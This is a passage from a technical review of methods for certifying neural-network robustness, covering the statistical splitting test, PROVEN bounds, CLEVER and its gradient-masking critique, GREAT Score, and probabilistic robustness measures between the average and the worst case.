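An assurance case often requires only knowing whether the failure probability is below some critical level $p_c$. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adapts splitting to test this. The method keeps very few samples, often just two. At each step it replaces the lowest-scoring sample with a copy of another, then moves the copy $t$ times without letting its score fall below that of the discarded sample.

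With two samples, each step roughly halves the estimated probability. It takes about 100 halvings to reach $10^{-30}$, but chance may make the levels rise faster or slower than expected, so the test continues for 167 steps. If no level has reached 0 by then, the network passes. The extra steps ensure that a network with a failure probability above $10^{-30}$ passes at most 1% of the time. At 40 moves per step, the test runs the network fewer than 7,000 times. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of $1/p_c$, whereas for PROVERO it grows with $1/p_c$ itself.

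The 1% guarantee is an advantage over the original splitting method, which has no such guarantee. But the guarantee is exact only if each moved copy is independent of the sample it came from, which is true only in the limit of very many moves.

Tit and colleagues compared the test with a formal verifier on five properties of each of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft. They set the critical probability $p_c$ to $10^{-50}$. The verifier proved the property in 107 of the 225 cases, and the test passed all of these. The test also passed 9 of the 112 cases where the verifier found the property false. Its decisions were the same in ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the 9 errors to a critical probability that was still too high. The errors could also occur if the samples never reached the violating region, and repeated runs would not distinguish the two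 causes.

On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.1, 85% of images passed the test, while an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove a true property, certified 22%. Tit and colleagues treat these figures as upper and lower bounds on the share of robust images, which leaves a wide gap. The test's strength is that it runs quickly on networks such verifiers cannot handle. On ResNet50, a standard network for large photographs, it took about 34 seconds and 1,500 runs per photograph at $p_c = 10^{-15}$ and a radius of 0.02.

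Neither version of splitting uses the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each input value. The Metropolis–Hastings moves are random, and in thousands of dimensions most of them don't raise the score. In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues use the gradient to steer the moves. They also replace the hard levels with a gradual preference for high scores, because gradient-based moves require smooth probabilities. On a linear classifier, where the true answer is known, the gradient helped only slightly at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and clearly at $10^{-12}$. They counted each gradient calculation as two runs of the network, so the comparison is fair. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which excludes random forests, for example.

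### Calculating a bound without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, obtain a bound on the failure probability without drawing any samples. They start from existing worst-case verifiers, which find a linear function of the input that is never larger than the network's margin, the lead of its answer over one particular rival. If the linear function is positive, so is the margin. A linear function of independent noise is easy to analyse, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

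$$\Pr[\text{margin}>0]\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\epsilon^2\lVert A\rVert^2}\right).$$

Here $\mu \ge 0$ is the linear function's value at the unchanged input, and $\lVert A\rVert$ is the length of its weight vector. Each input value changes independently and symmetrically by at most $\epsilon$.

The inequality that was wasteful for counting errors works well here because it accounts for how thousands of small changes cancel out. A 99.99% probability of no error requires $\mu$ to be 4.3 times $\epsilon\lVert A\rVert$. The factor rises only to 7.4 for one error in a trillion. A worst-case guarantee for 784 equally weighted values requires a factor of 28.

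These factors suggest that accepting a 0.01% failure probability could increase the certified radius more than sixfold. The measured gains were much smaller. For a two-layer network on handwritten digits, the radius rose from 0.0316 to 0.0556, or 76%. For a five-layer network on small photographs, it rose from 0.00228 to 0.00264, which is still a radius of less than one of the 255 brightness steps on the usual scale. The gains were probably small because the linear function must stay below the margin for every change in the perturbation set, including the worst one. This bound becomes looser as the radius grows, and the gains shrank with depth in most of the experiments. PROVEN therefore keeps much of the conservatism of the worst-case verifiers that supply its linear functions.

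Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence level, which can be confusing because it is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that holds with certainty if the noise meets the conditions. The bound covers one rival category at a time, so with ten categories, bounding the probability of any error requires adding up nine failure probabilities.

For Gaussian noise, their result is only an approximation, because the linear function is valid only inside the perturbation set and Gaussian noise has no upper limit. They set the radius to three standard deviations, which contains the noise on a single value 99.7% of the time. If 784 values vary independently, all of them stay inside only about 12% of the time.

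### When the estimates go wrong

Splitting depends on the moves in step 5 to turn copies of a few survivors into nearly fresh random samples. When the chains of moves mix poorly, the copies stay near where they started and rarely find the regions that lead to higher scores. The levels then rise too slowly, and the algorithm multiplies by 0.1 too many times. The resulting estimate is too low, which is dangerous in an assurance case because it makes the system seem safer than it is.

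Tit and colleagues tested the software that Webb and colleagues had published. On a digit classifier with a failure probability of about $3\times10^{-16}$, that software needed at least 500 moves per round to reach the right value, while the gradient method needed 10. With fewer moves, the software's estimates were orders of magnitude too low. On ResNet18, a network for large photographs, it returned an estimate of zero even with many samples and moves, although the failure probability was about 1 in 100 million.

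That reference value comes from the gradient method, so it isn't independent evidence, and it concerns only one photograph. But a version of the method without gradients gave similar, though noisier, results. Plain sampling could check the value directly, since a billion draws should produce about 11 errors if it is right.

Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many runs is correct, but a typical run may still be wrong. If the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimator that returns zero 99 times out of 100 and one in a million the other time is unbiased. A sensible precaution is to increase the number of moves until the estimate stops rising.

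More moves may not help when the levels lead away from a region of errors. Suppose that random noise lands in a pocket of errors once in a million draws, and that the network is confident of the right answer everywhere around the pocket. Elsewhere, the score rises gently towards a second group of errors with a probability of one in a billion. An initial set of 10,000 samples misses the pocket 99% of the time. The algorithm then discards the samples near the pocket, because their scores are low, and follows the gentle slope to an estimate of about one in a billion. Nearly every run will give a similar estimate, so the error bars will be small, but the estimate will be a thousand times too low. Three million plain draws would hit the pocket with a probability of 95%, so plain sampling is worth running as a check even when it can't confirm the estimate.

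Importance sampling, another standard technique for rare events, has a similar weakness. It draws samples from a distribution centred on the most probable error and weights each one to correct for the change in distribution. Bai and colleagues explain that the relative error becomes very large if there are two separate regions of errors and the sampler is centred on only one, because samples rarely land in the other region but can receive enormous weights when they do. If the regions are equally probable, a typical run returns about half of the true value. Their method searches for all the regions by solving a series of optimisation problems, which is possible for piecewise linear networks with noise that is Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.

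All of these methods also take the perturbation distribution as given, and most of the experiments above use uniform noise because it is convenient. The choice of distribution matters much more for rare errors than for common ones. In the flat-boundary formula of the previous section, a boundary six standard deviations away gives a failure probability of 1 in a billion. If the real noise has a standard deviation only 10% larger, the probability is 25 times higher. For a boundary two standard deviations away, the same change raises the probability from 2.3% to 3.5%. Few people know the noise of a camera in service to within 10%, so uncertainty about the noise will often affect the estimate more than sampling error does. And if a smear on the lens makes the classifier fail on one photograph in a million, the estimated $3\times10^{-16}$ chance of failure from sensor noise contributes almost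 nothing to the system's failure rate.

An output of zero means at best that the failure probability is below $P_{\min}$, and the ResNet18 result suggests that it does not always guarantee that. A correct zero is still compatible with errors close to the input. The previous section's flat boundary had a failure probability of about $2\times10^{-169}$, far below $10^{-109}$, so splitting with that threshold would return zero even though an attacker could cause an error every time. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may miss such errors.

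## Why have robustness scores failed as lower bounds?

An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because a better attack might find a closer one. A guarantee needs a lower limit, a distance within which no error lies.

Exact verification can supply one, but in 2018 it was practical only for very small networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the lower limit for networks of any size without running an attack. (Weng also led the work on PROVEN.)

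### From slope to distance

Let $z_j(x)$ again be the network's output for category $j$, and let $c$ be its answer on the unchanged input. The margin over a rival category $j$ is $m_j(x)=z_c(x)-z_j(x)$, and the answer cannot change to $j$ while this margin is positive.

Suppose that the margin never changes by more than $L_j$ per unit of distance. The smallest number for which this is true is the Lipschitz constant, which is the margin's steepest slope. A change $\delta$ can then lower the margin by at most $L_j$ times its length:

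$$m_j(x+\delta)\;\ge\;m_j(x)-L_j\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The right-hand side stays positive until the length of $\delta$ reaches $m_j(x)/L_j$. No error can therefore be closer than the smallest of these ratios:

$$\beta=\min_{j\neq c}\frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

For example, with a margin of 6 and a steepest slope of 12, no error lies within 0.5 of the input. Only slopes near the input matter, so we can use the steepest slope within a ball of radius $R$ around it, as long as we never claim a distance greater than $R$. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

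The argument so far is a proof, though $L_j$ is hard to find. The steepest slope of the margin at a single point is easy to calculate, since it is the length of the gradient there. But the ball contains infinitely many points, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the local constant exactly is NP-complete, which makes it intractable for large networks.

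The largest slope measured at a set of random points can never exceed the true maximum, so any sampling error makes the slope too small and the safe distance too large. If the steepest sampled slope in the example were 8 instead of 12, the formula would give 0.75 as the safe distance, even though there could be an error at 0.5.

### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

CLEVER tries to estimate how far the true maximum lies beyond the sampled slopes. For one input and one rival category, the algorithm works as follows:

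1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball around the input. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5.
2. Calculate the length of the margin's gradient at each point.
3. Keep the largest length in the batch.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
6. Divide the margin by the fitted location parameter, and return the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

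The reverse Weibull distribution has the cumulative probability

$$G(y)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c'}\right]\quad\text{for } y<a,$$

where $b$ sets the scale, $c'$ sets the shape, and the location parameter $a$ is the largest possible value. Extreme value theory shows that if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has an upper end, as the slopes of a Lipschitz function must.

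They tested the fit and could not reject it for at least 93% of images on any network. This is weaker support than it seems, because they tested each curve on the same 500 numbers they had fitted it to, which makes the test easy to pass. The test also checks the curve only where there are data, and $a$ lies beyond all of them. Their appendix shows that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, the gradient takes only finitely many lengths. The maximum therefore settles on a single value as the sample grows, leaving no stable distribution to fit. Large networks have so many possible lengths that this may not matter much in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

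CLEVER uses the gradient to find the worst direction at each sampled point, which avoids the cancellation that makes random noise so much weaker than an attack. But it checks only a sample of locations. If a steep region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, all 512,000 points miss it 95% of the time, and the fitted curve can't account for it. CLEVER also measures slopes almost only near the surface of the ball, at distance 5 from the centre, although attacks often find errors closer than 1. In a ball of that radius with 3,072 dimensions, the chance that a uniform draw lands within 4.9 of the centre is about $10^{-27}$.

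### How the score compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks: four on handwritten digits, four on small photographs and three on large photographs. They compared CLEVER with the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. They did not compare CLEVER with exact distances.

The average CLEVER score was usually below the attack distance, as a lower bound must be, but it was higher in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target category. The table shows three of these five, along with two combinations where the score was below the attack distance.

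| Network | Target category | Average CLEVER score | Average C&W distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, large photographs | Random | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| MobileNet, large photographs | Random | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| Two-layer network, small photographs | Strongest rival | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| Two-layer network, digits | Strongest rival | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| Network with bounded ReLU, digits | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |

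In the last three rows, the attack had already found errors closer to the images than the CLEVER score, which would be impossible if the score were a lower bound.

The averages also hide failures on individual images. On Inception-v3, a network for large photographs, CLEVER exceeded the C&W distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target category. On the other two large networks, it did so on at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the excess on Inception-v3 as fairly small and conclude that the score is accurate for most images. But a score below the attack distance can still be too high to be a lower bound, so these percentages are minimum failure rates.

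### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how the score can fail completely. His example takes any vulnerable network $g$ and first rounds each input value up to the next of 255 steps per unit:

$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil 255x\rceil}{255}.$$

Ordinary image files already store brightness in multiples of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rounding doesn't change them. An adversarial example stored in such a file therefore fools both $f$ and $g$. But the rounding function is flat except at the edges of its steps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on an edge, so every sampled gradient is zero, as is the estimated slope. Dividing the margin by zero gives infinity, so the algorithm would return its maximum score, $R$.

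Goodfellow argued that CLEVER is vulnerable to gradient masking, as are many of the attacks it was meant to replace.

Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, to answer the objection that a staircase has no Lipschitz constant and so the theorem never applied to it. The function then has a very large Lipschitz constant, and a correct calculation would give a true but useless lower bound close to zero. As the ramps become narrower, the chance that CLEVER samples one shrinks towards zero.

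The ramps have to be extremely narrow. In Goodfellow's illustration they are a fifth as wide as a step, but in an image with 3,072 values, that would put about 600 of the values on a ramp at any sampled point. For all 512,000 points to miss every ramp with 95% probability, the ramps could take up only about one part in 30 billion of each step. For most brightness values, that is far narrower than the gap between neighbouring numbers in the usual 32-bit format, so the ramp would behave as a jump on a computer.

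Goodfellow also argues more generally that no real program strictly meets the theorem's conditions, because digital computers round values and so every function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. Rounding can also remove a gradient. A sigmoid unit maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and at an input of 20 its true slope is about 2 in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic its output rounds to exactly 1, so the usual slope formula, output times one minus output, gives zero.

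CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished. Goodfellow sums up the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often masking affects ordinary networks. But the failures in Weng and colleagues' own results show that the score can be too high even when nobody has tried to hide the gradient.

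### What the reply repaired

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a reply by CLEVER's creators, argues that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input, and that it uses the raw outputs, before any final squeezing function that might saturate. Gradients come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule through the network, rather than from comparing outputs at neighbouring points, where rounding causes larger errors.

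For steps like the staircase, they borrow Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a method that attackers had developed against masked gradients. BPDA runs the network with the real rounding step but calculates the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged. This works when the step's output is close to its input.

"On Extensions of CLEVER: A Neural Network Robustness Evaluation Algorithm" tested BPDA on a 121-layer network with 100 large photographs. One version of the network reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. For random target categories, the average score was 0.356 without either transformation, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the masking steps no longer raised the score with BPDA. The average attack distance for the same images was 0.528.

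BPDA solves the problem when the assessor knows about the masking step and can replace it with a good approximation. It does not help with unnoticed steps or with units that saturate inside the network, and Weng and colleagues make their claim conditional on backpropagation not failing. With BPDA, the score also describes the smooth substitute instead of the network in use. Reducing a pixel's brightness to 3 bits turns 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so raising one pixel by a single level can change the network's input by 32 levels. Even with the exact slope of the substitute, the score would not be a lower bound on the change to the original image needed to alter its classification.

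Their second extension accounts for how quickly the slope changes. If $b$ is the slope at the input itself and $a$ now stands for the greatest curvature in the ball, the margin is at least $m-b\lVert\delta\rVert-\tfrac12a\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and no error lies within

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2am}}{a},$$

again capped at $R$. This requires a network with smooth units, which excludes ReLU networks. On a seven-layer network for small photographs, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the strongest rival, but only 24% when it was random. In either case, CLEVER still has to estimate the largest value, here $a$, from random samples. On the staircase the sampled curvature would be zero as well, so this extension does nothing about masking.

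Webb and colleagues, citing Goodfellow, wrote that CLEVER's estimate is often higher than an upper limit on the true distance. The measurements show this happening often for Inception-v3 but not for the other two large networks. Webb and colleagues also point out that CLEVER needs a separate gradient for every rival category at every sampled point. One batch on Inception-v3 took 8.9 seconds, so the full 500 batches would take 74 minutes per photograph for one rival category and about 51 days for all 999. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores, but using fewer batches makes it easier to miss a steep region.

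Some later papers still don't clearly distinguish estimates from bounds. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting* mentions CLEVER right after noting that various works aim to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, presents CLEVER as an estimate from sampled gradients.

### GREAT Score and the confidence of a classifier

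Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, calculate a score without any gradients. They take 500 images from a generator, a model that produces synthetic images, and run the classifier once on each. If the correct category has confidence $p_y$ and the strongest rival $p_k$, both between 0 and 1, the score for that image is

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max(p_y-p_k,\,0),$$

so it can be at most 1.253. The GREAT Score is the average over all images. Li and colleagues report that it runs up to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. They also make a stronger claim for it than CLEVER's creators did. They call the score for each generated image a certified distance.

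The factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ is related to Stein's lemma, a result about averages over Gaussian noise. Averaging a margin between −1 and 1 over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 limits the slope of the averaged margin to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8 per unit of distance. Dividing the averaged margin by this slope gives a valid distance for the averaged classifier. However, the theorem covers any classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, and without averaging, those outputs can be arbitrarily steep.

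The score can rise without the classifier becoming more robust. Classifiers usually divide their raw outputs by a number called the temperature before turning them into confidences. Lowering the temperature moves the confidences towards 0 and 1 but doesn't change which category comes first. If every image lies 0.1 from the decision boundary, a low enough temperature brings the score close to 1.25, while the nearest error is still 0.1 away.

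Li and colleagues adjust the temperature to make the ranking of models agree better with the distances that the C&W attack finds. This calibration raised one model's score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing any of its answers. The distance to the nearest error depends only on those answers, so it stayed the same while the score grew ninefold. The calibration also improved the rank correlation with the RobustBench leaderboard from 0.66 to 0.90, so the score may be useful for ranking models.

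Their results also contradict the certificate for the calibrated scores. On generated images, the top-ranked model's accuracy was 87.2% under AutoAttack at distance 0.5. If the score were a lower bound for each image, it could be at most 0.5 on the 12.8% of images the model misclassified and at most 1.253 on the rest, so the average could be at most 1.157. The calibrated average is 1.216. The same calculation gives a contradiction for 10 of the 17 models. Before calibration, the averages were between 0.11 and 0.58, too low for this calculation to contradict, and in a check of one model on 20 images the score was below the C&W distance every time. Those results are consistent with a lower bound but don't establish one.

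Li and colleagues also prove how many images are enough for a reliable average score. For 500 images, their formula guarantees only that the average is within about 0.8 of the true mean at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees about 0.08. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem here, and averaging over more images would not correct scores that are too high.

An assessor who has the model can look for such failures by attacking the same images. This is harder with a remote service. Li and colleagues scored six online services that classify faces by gender, using only the confidences that the services returned, and the total scores ranged from 0.58 to 1.05. A provider could raise its total by changing the temperature. For one service, they ranked groups of faces both by score and by the results of a black-box attack. The rankings agreed, but that doesn't test whether the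 distances are correct.

### Scores from 2026

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) divides the GREAT Score by category, which shows differences that a single average hides. Cats were the weakest category in 76% of the 17 models for small photographs. The paper also claims that the per-category scores are certified, and this claim has the same flaw as the original. It describes the lowest score as a level guaranteed for every category, but that score is an average within a category, so half of the cat images could have a score of zero.

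They also choose the temperature without running attacks, by maximising the correlation between the scores and model accuracy on unchanged images. They justify this by saying that, within the same family of defences, more robust models tend to be more accurate, but in *PRBench* adversarial training raised robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on unchanged images. Their scores still had a rank correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench for small photographs. But the procedure no longer produces attack distances, which could have shown that a score was too high.

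Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an input and still have an arbitrarily steep slope nearby. A score that uses only the output at that input therefore can't limit the slope. A steep slope doesn't necessarily lead to an error, but without a limit on the slope, the margin can't guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest error.

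Asante and colleagues' own score compares an image with an altered copy, for example one that is flipped or has a part erased, and divides the change in the outputs by the change in the input. If the copy lies within the neighbourhood, this ratio cannot exceed the steepest slope there. A high value is therefore good evidence of instability, but a low value may only mean that the copy does not lie in the steep direction. They use the score to choose which 20% to 30% of images in each training batch to attack. A wrong choice there reduces robustness somewhat but does not create a false guarantee.

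A lower bound on distance requires an upper bound on the slope. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates proven upper bounds on the slope in regions around an input. It compares these bounds with the failure rates of an ordinary and a robustly trained network under PGD attacks at distances from 1/256 to 1/2, and finds that the two measures agree on which network is more robust. If a bound on the slope is too loose, the calculated distance is too small, and an assurance case based on that distance would understate the network's robustness.

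## Are there useful measures between the average and the worst case?

Suppose that one in ten random changes to a photograph makes a classifier confident of a wrong answer. The average loss can still look acceptable because the other changes are harmless, while the worst-case loss would be just as high if the error occurred once in a billion changes. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) proposed a sliding scale between the two, and other researchers have proposed alternatives. All of these measures use the losses that random changes to one input produce, but they differ in how much weight they give to the highest losses.

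### Ten changes to one photograph

Take ten equally likely changes to a photograph, with these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8, 5.0

The loss is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. With only two categories, a loss above 0.69 means the confidence is below 50%, so the last two changes cause errors. The failure probability is 20%, and the photograph is not worst-case robust.

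Rice and colleagues' scale uses a norm. It raises each loss to a power $q$, averages the results and takes the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average, and it approaches the maximum as $q$ grows.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) argues that this norm is hard to calculate during training and that it is unclear what a given $q$ implies about errors. It instead uses a tolerance $\rho$, the share of random changes on which the model may fail. The resulting measure, the $\rho$-essential supremum, is the smallest number that at most a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed. With $\rho$ = 0.1, one of the ten losses may exceed this number, so the measure is 1.8.

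Conditional value-at-risk, which comes from finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction of changes. Over the worst 20%, it is (5.0 + 1.8)/2, or 3.4.

| Measure | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | | 0.90 |
| Norm | $q$ = 2 | 1.70 |
| Norm | $q$ = 10 | 3.97 |
| Norm | $q$ = 100 | 4.89 |
| Tolerance | $\rho$ = 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Tolerance | $\rho$ = 0.1 | 1.80 |
| Mean of the worst losses | worst 50% | 1.62 |
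| Mean of the worst losses | worst 20% | 3.40 |
| Mean of the worst losses | worst 10% | 5.00 |
| Maximum | | 5.00 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the result is lower than the average, so this measure isn't always between the average and the worst case. It also doesn't depend on how bad the tolerated losses are. If the highest loss were 50 instead of 5, the value at $\rho$ = 0.1 would still be 1.8, but the mean of the worst 20% would rise to 25.9.

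Setting $\rho$ = 0.5 gives the average only if the losses have the same mean and median. Robey and colleagues instead write that it gives the average when the perturbation distribution is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian noise are. Here the median loss is 0.3 and the mean is 0.9. Losses are often lopsided in this way because most perturbations are harmless.

If the loss is 1 when an error occurs and 0 otherwise, all three measures depend only on the failure probability $p$. The norm is $p^{1/q}$, the mean over the worst share $\rho$ is $p/\rho$ (capped at 1), and the tolerance measure is 1 if $p$ exceeds $\rho$ and 0 otherwise. For a single input, they therefore give no information about errors beyond $p$. Because the norm depends on $p$, it is also hard to estimate when $p$ is small. At $q$ = 100, a failure probability of one in a billion gives a norm of 0.81, but a million random draws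 would almost certainly contain no errors, so the estimate would be zero.

The tolerance is more useful across many inputs. Robey and colleagues report ProbAcc($\rho$), the share of test inputs on which at least $1-\rho$ of the random changes leave the answer correct. The four images in the first section's toy example had probabilistic robustness of 1, 0.999, 0.99 and 0.6, so ProbAcc is 25% at $\rho$ = 0 (the same as the worst-case average), 50% at $\rho$ = 0.001 and 75% at $\rho$ = 0.01. ProbAcc also distinguishes the two classifiers from the first section that share an average of 99%. At $\rho$ = 0.005, it is 0% for the one that fails on 1% of changes to every input and 99% for the one that always fails on 1% of inputs.

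### What training for these measures achieved

Robey and colleagues wanted to train networks to meet a tolerance, but the $\rho$-essential supremum is not smooth enough to optimise well. Conditional value-at-risk over the worst share $\rho$ is never smaller than this supremum, so they minimise it instead. For each training image, their algorithm draws random changes and adjusts a threshold until about a share $\rho$ of the losses exceeds it. It then updates the network to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the threshold.

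The first three columns of figures in the table are their results on CIFAR-10 for uniform noise within 8/255. The last column, added here, is ProbAcc divided by accuracy on unchanged images. It shows approximately how the networks compare on the images they classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Unchanged images | Under PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | ProbAcc(0.01), initially correct images |
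|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% | 84% |
| Norm (Rice and colleagues' method) | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% | 88% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% | 98% |
| Worst share (Robey and colleagues) | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% | 94% |

Training on the worst share kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy and had the highest ProbAcc. Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six percentage points over every other method, but the next best, a variant of adversarial training, scored 82.90%, which is only 5.65 points behind. The norm-based method had a lower ProbAcc than ordinary training, but these figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method, so they may not show the norm-based method at its best.

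In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues object that the published code included images that the network misclassified even when unchanged. They worry that a consistently wrong answer could be counted as robust, but Robey and colleagues' score requires the correct label, so such an answer already counts as a failure. Including those images lowered the scores, especially for networks with poor accuracy on unchanged images. Removing them puts adversarial training ahead, as the last column shows.

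Zhang and colleagues retrained the networks and counted only images that were classified correctly without noise. ProbAcc(0.01) was 98.01% with adversarial training and 92.56% with Robey and colleagues' method. Simply adding uniform noise to the training images gave 94.9%. The change of denominator can't fully explain the difference from the original results. As shares of all images, Robey and colleagues' method gets about 83% and ordinary training about 85%, while in the original paper their method was more than nine points ahead. The network retrained with their method was also less accurate on unchanged images, at 89.91% instead of 93.82%. Something else differed between the two experiments, perhaps the tuning, and the method's original advantage seems fragile.

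Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* each pass through the data took 61 seconds, compared with 30 for adversarial training with PGD. The method's advantage in generalizing to new images did hold up. At a radius of 0.03, its probabilistic robustness was 3.9 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, while the gap for adversarial training was 11.4 points.

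Neither paper found much protection against strong attacks on photographs. On handwritten digits, with a much larger perturbation radius of 0.3, Robey and colleagues' network classified 26.03% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 94.45% for the adversarially trained network. Their ProbAcc(0.01) scores were almost identical, at 98.54% and 98.34%.

### When nobody knows the perturbation distribution

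The measures so far take a perturbation distribution as given. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption and ask for the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of allowed distributions:

$$N(x,y)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

They call this non-parametric probabilistic robustness. If every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ stays inside the perturbation set, then for any $\omega$ in $\mathcal{P}$

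$$W(x,y)\;\le\;N(x,y)\;\le\;P(x,y).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $\omega$ is one of the distributions the minimum is taken over. The left-hand one follows from the first section's result that $W$ never exceeds $P$, which is true for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ and still holds after averaging over inputs.

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution, $N$ equals $W$. If one change causes an error, a distribution that puts all of its probability on that change always produces an error, so the minimum is 0, however rare the change would be under ordinary noise. In the toy example, $N$ would be 25%, the worst-case value.

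Limiting the probability of any single change gives a measure between the average and the worst case. The four images in that example each had 1,000 possible changes, of which 0, 1, 10 and 400 respectively caused errors. If no change may have a probability above 1%, ten times its equal share, the worst allowed distributions cause errors 0%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the time. The average of $N$ is then about 72%, compared with just under 90% for equal probabilities. This is the same calculation as conditional value-at-risk over the worst tenth of changes. In general, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of changes is the highest average loss that can result from making some changes up to $1/\rho$ times as likely as before.

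Banning single-point distributions would not be enough. If the errors fill even a tiny region, a continuous distribution can place all its noise there, and the model will fail every time. Getting a value between the average and the worst case therefore requires a limit on how concentrated the noise can be, and that limit largely determines the value.

The paper derives no such limit from an application. In practice, the limit comes from the estimator, which works as follows:

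1. Freeze the classifier and train a small second network that takes the classifier's features of an image, its label, both or neither.
2. Let this second network set the weights, centres and spreads of a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions with 128 or 256 dimensions.
3. Draw random changes from the mixture, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and squash them so that no pixel value changes by more than the radius.
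4. Adjust the second network by gradient descent so that these changes shrink the classifier's margin for the correct answer.
5. Draw changes from the finished mixture for each test image and count the correct answers.

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10 with $K$ = 7 and a radius of 16/255, as shares of the images that each network classified correctly without noise.

| Network | AutoAttack | Learned mixture | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
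|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 76.29% | 95.28% | 97.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 86.84% | 92.42% | 94.94% |
| VGG-16 | 0.00% | 74.53% | 89.08% | 93.36% |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.01% | 81.32% | 94.20% | 96.25% |

In all 12 combinations of network and dataset, the network was less robust to the learned noise mixture than to the fixed noises, but more robust to it than to the attacks. The ranking of networks also depended on the noise, with ResNet-18 the most robust to uniform noise and ResNet-50 the most robust to the learned noise. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, the learned noise caused errors on ResNet-18 about 9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for uniform noise. An assessor who assumed uniform noise could therefore underestimate the error rate by a factor of about 13, even with the same perturbation set.

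Wang and colleagues present the result as a conservative estimate of how robust a model is "at least". But the mixtures are only some of the possible distributions, and the optimisation may not find the worst of them. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on $N$, which they acknowledge in an appendix. Robust accuracy is likewise an upper limit on the worst-case share.

The estimate is an upper limit and can be far above the true value. For one ResNet-18 at 16/255, it ranged from 36.92% to 85.36% depending on the estimator's settings. The lowest figure is the most informative, and it is less than half of the 76.29% in the main results. It came from a version that sets every pixel change directly, which the main experiments left out because its training was unstable and it would not scale to larger images. In a separate test on a small subset of images, the estimate with $K$ = 3 fell from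 39% after 100 passes of training to 25% after 500. The main results used 50 passes.

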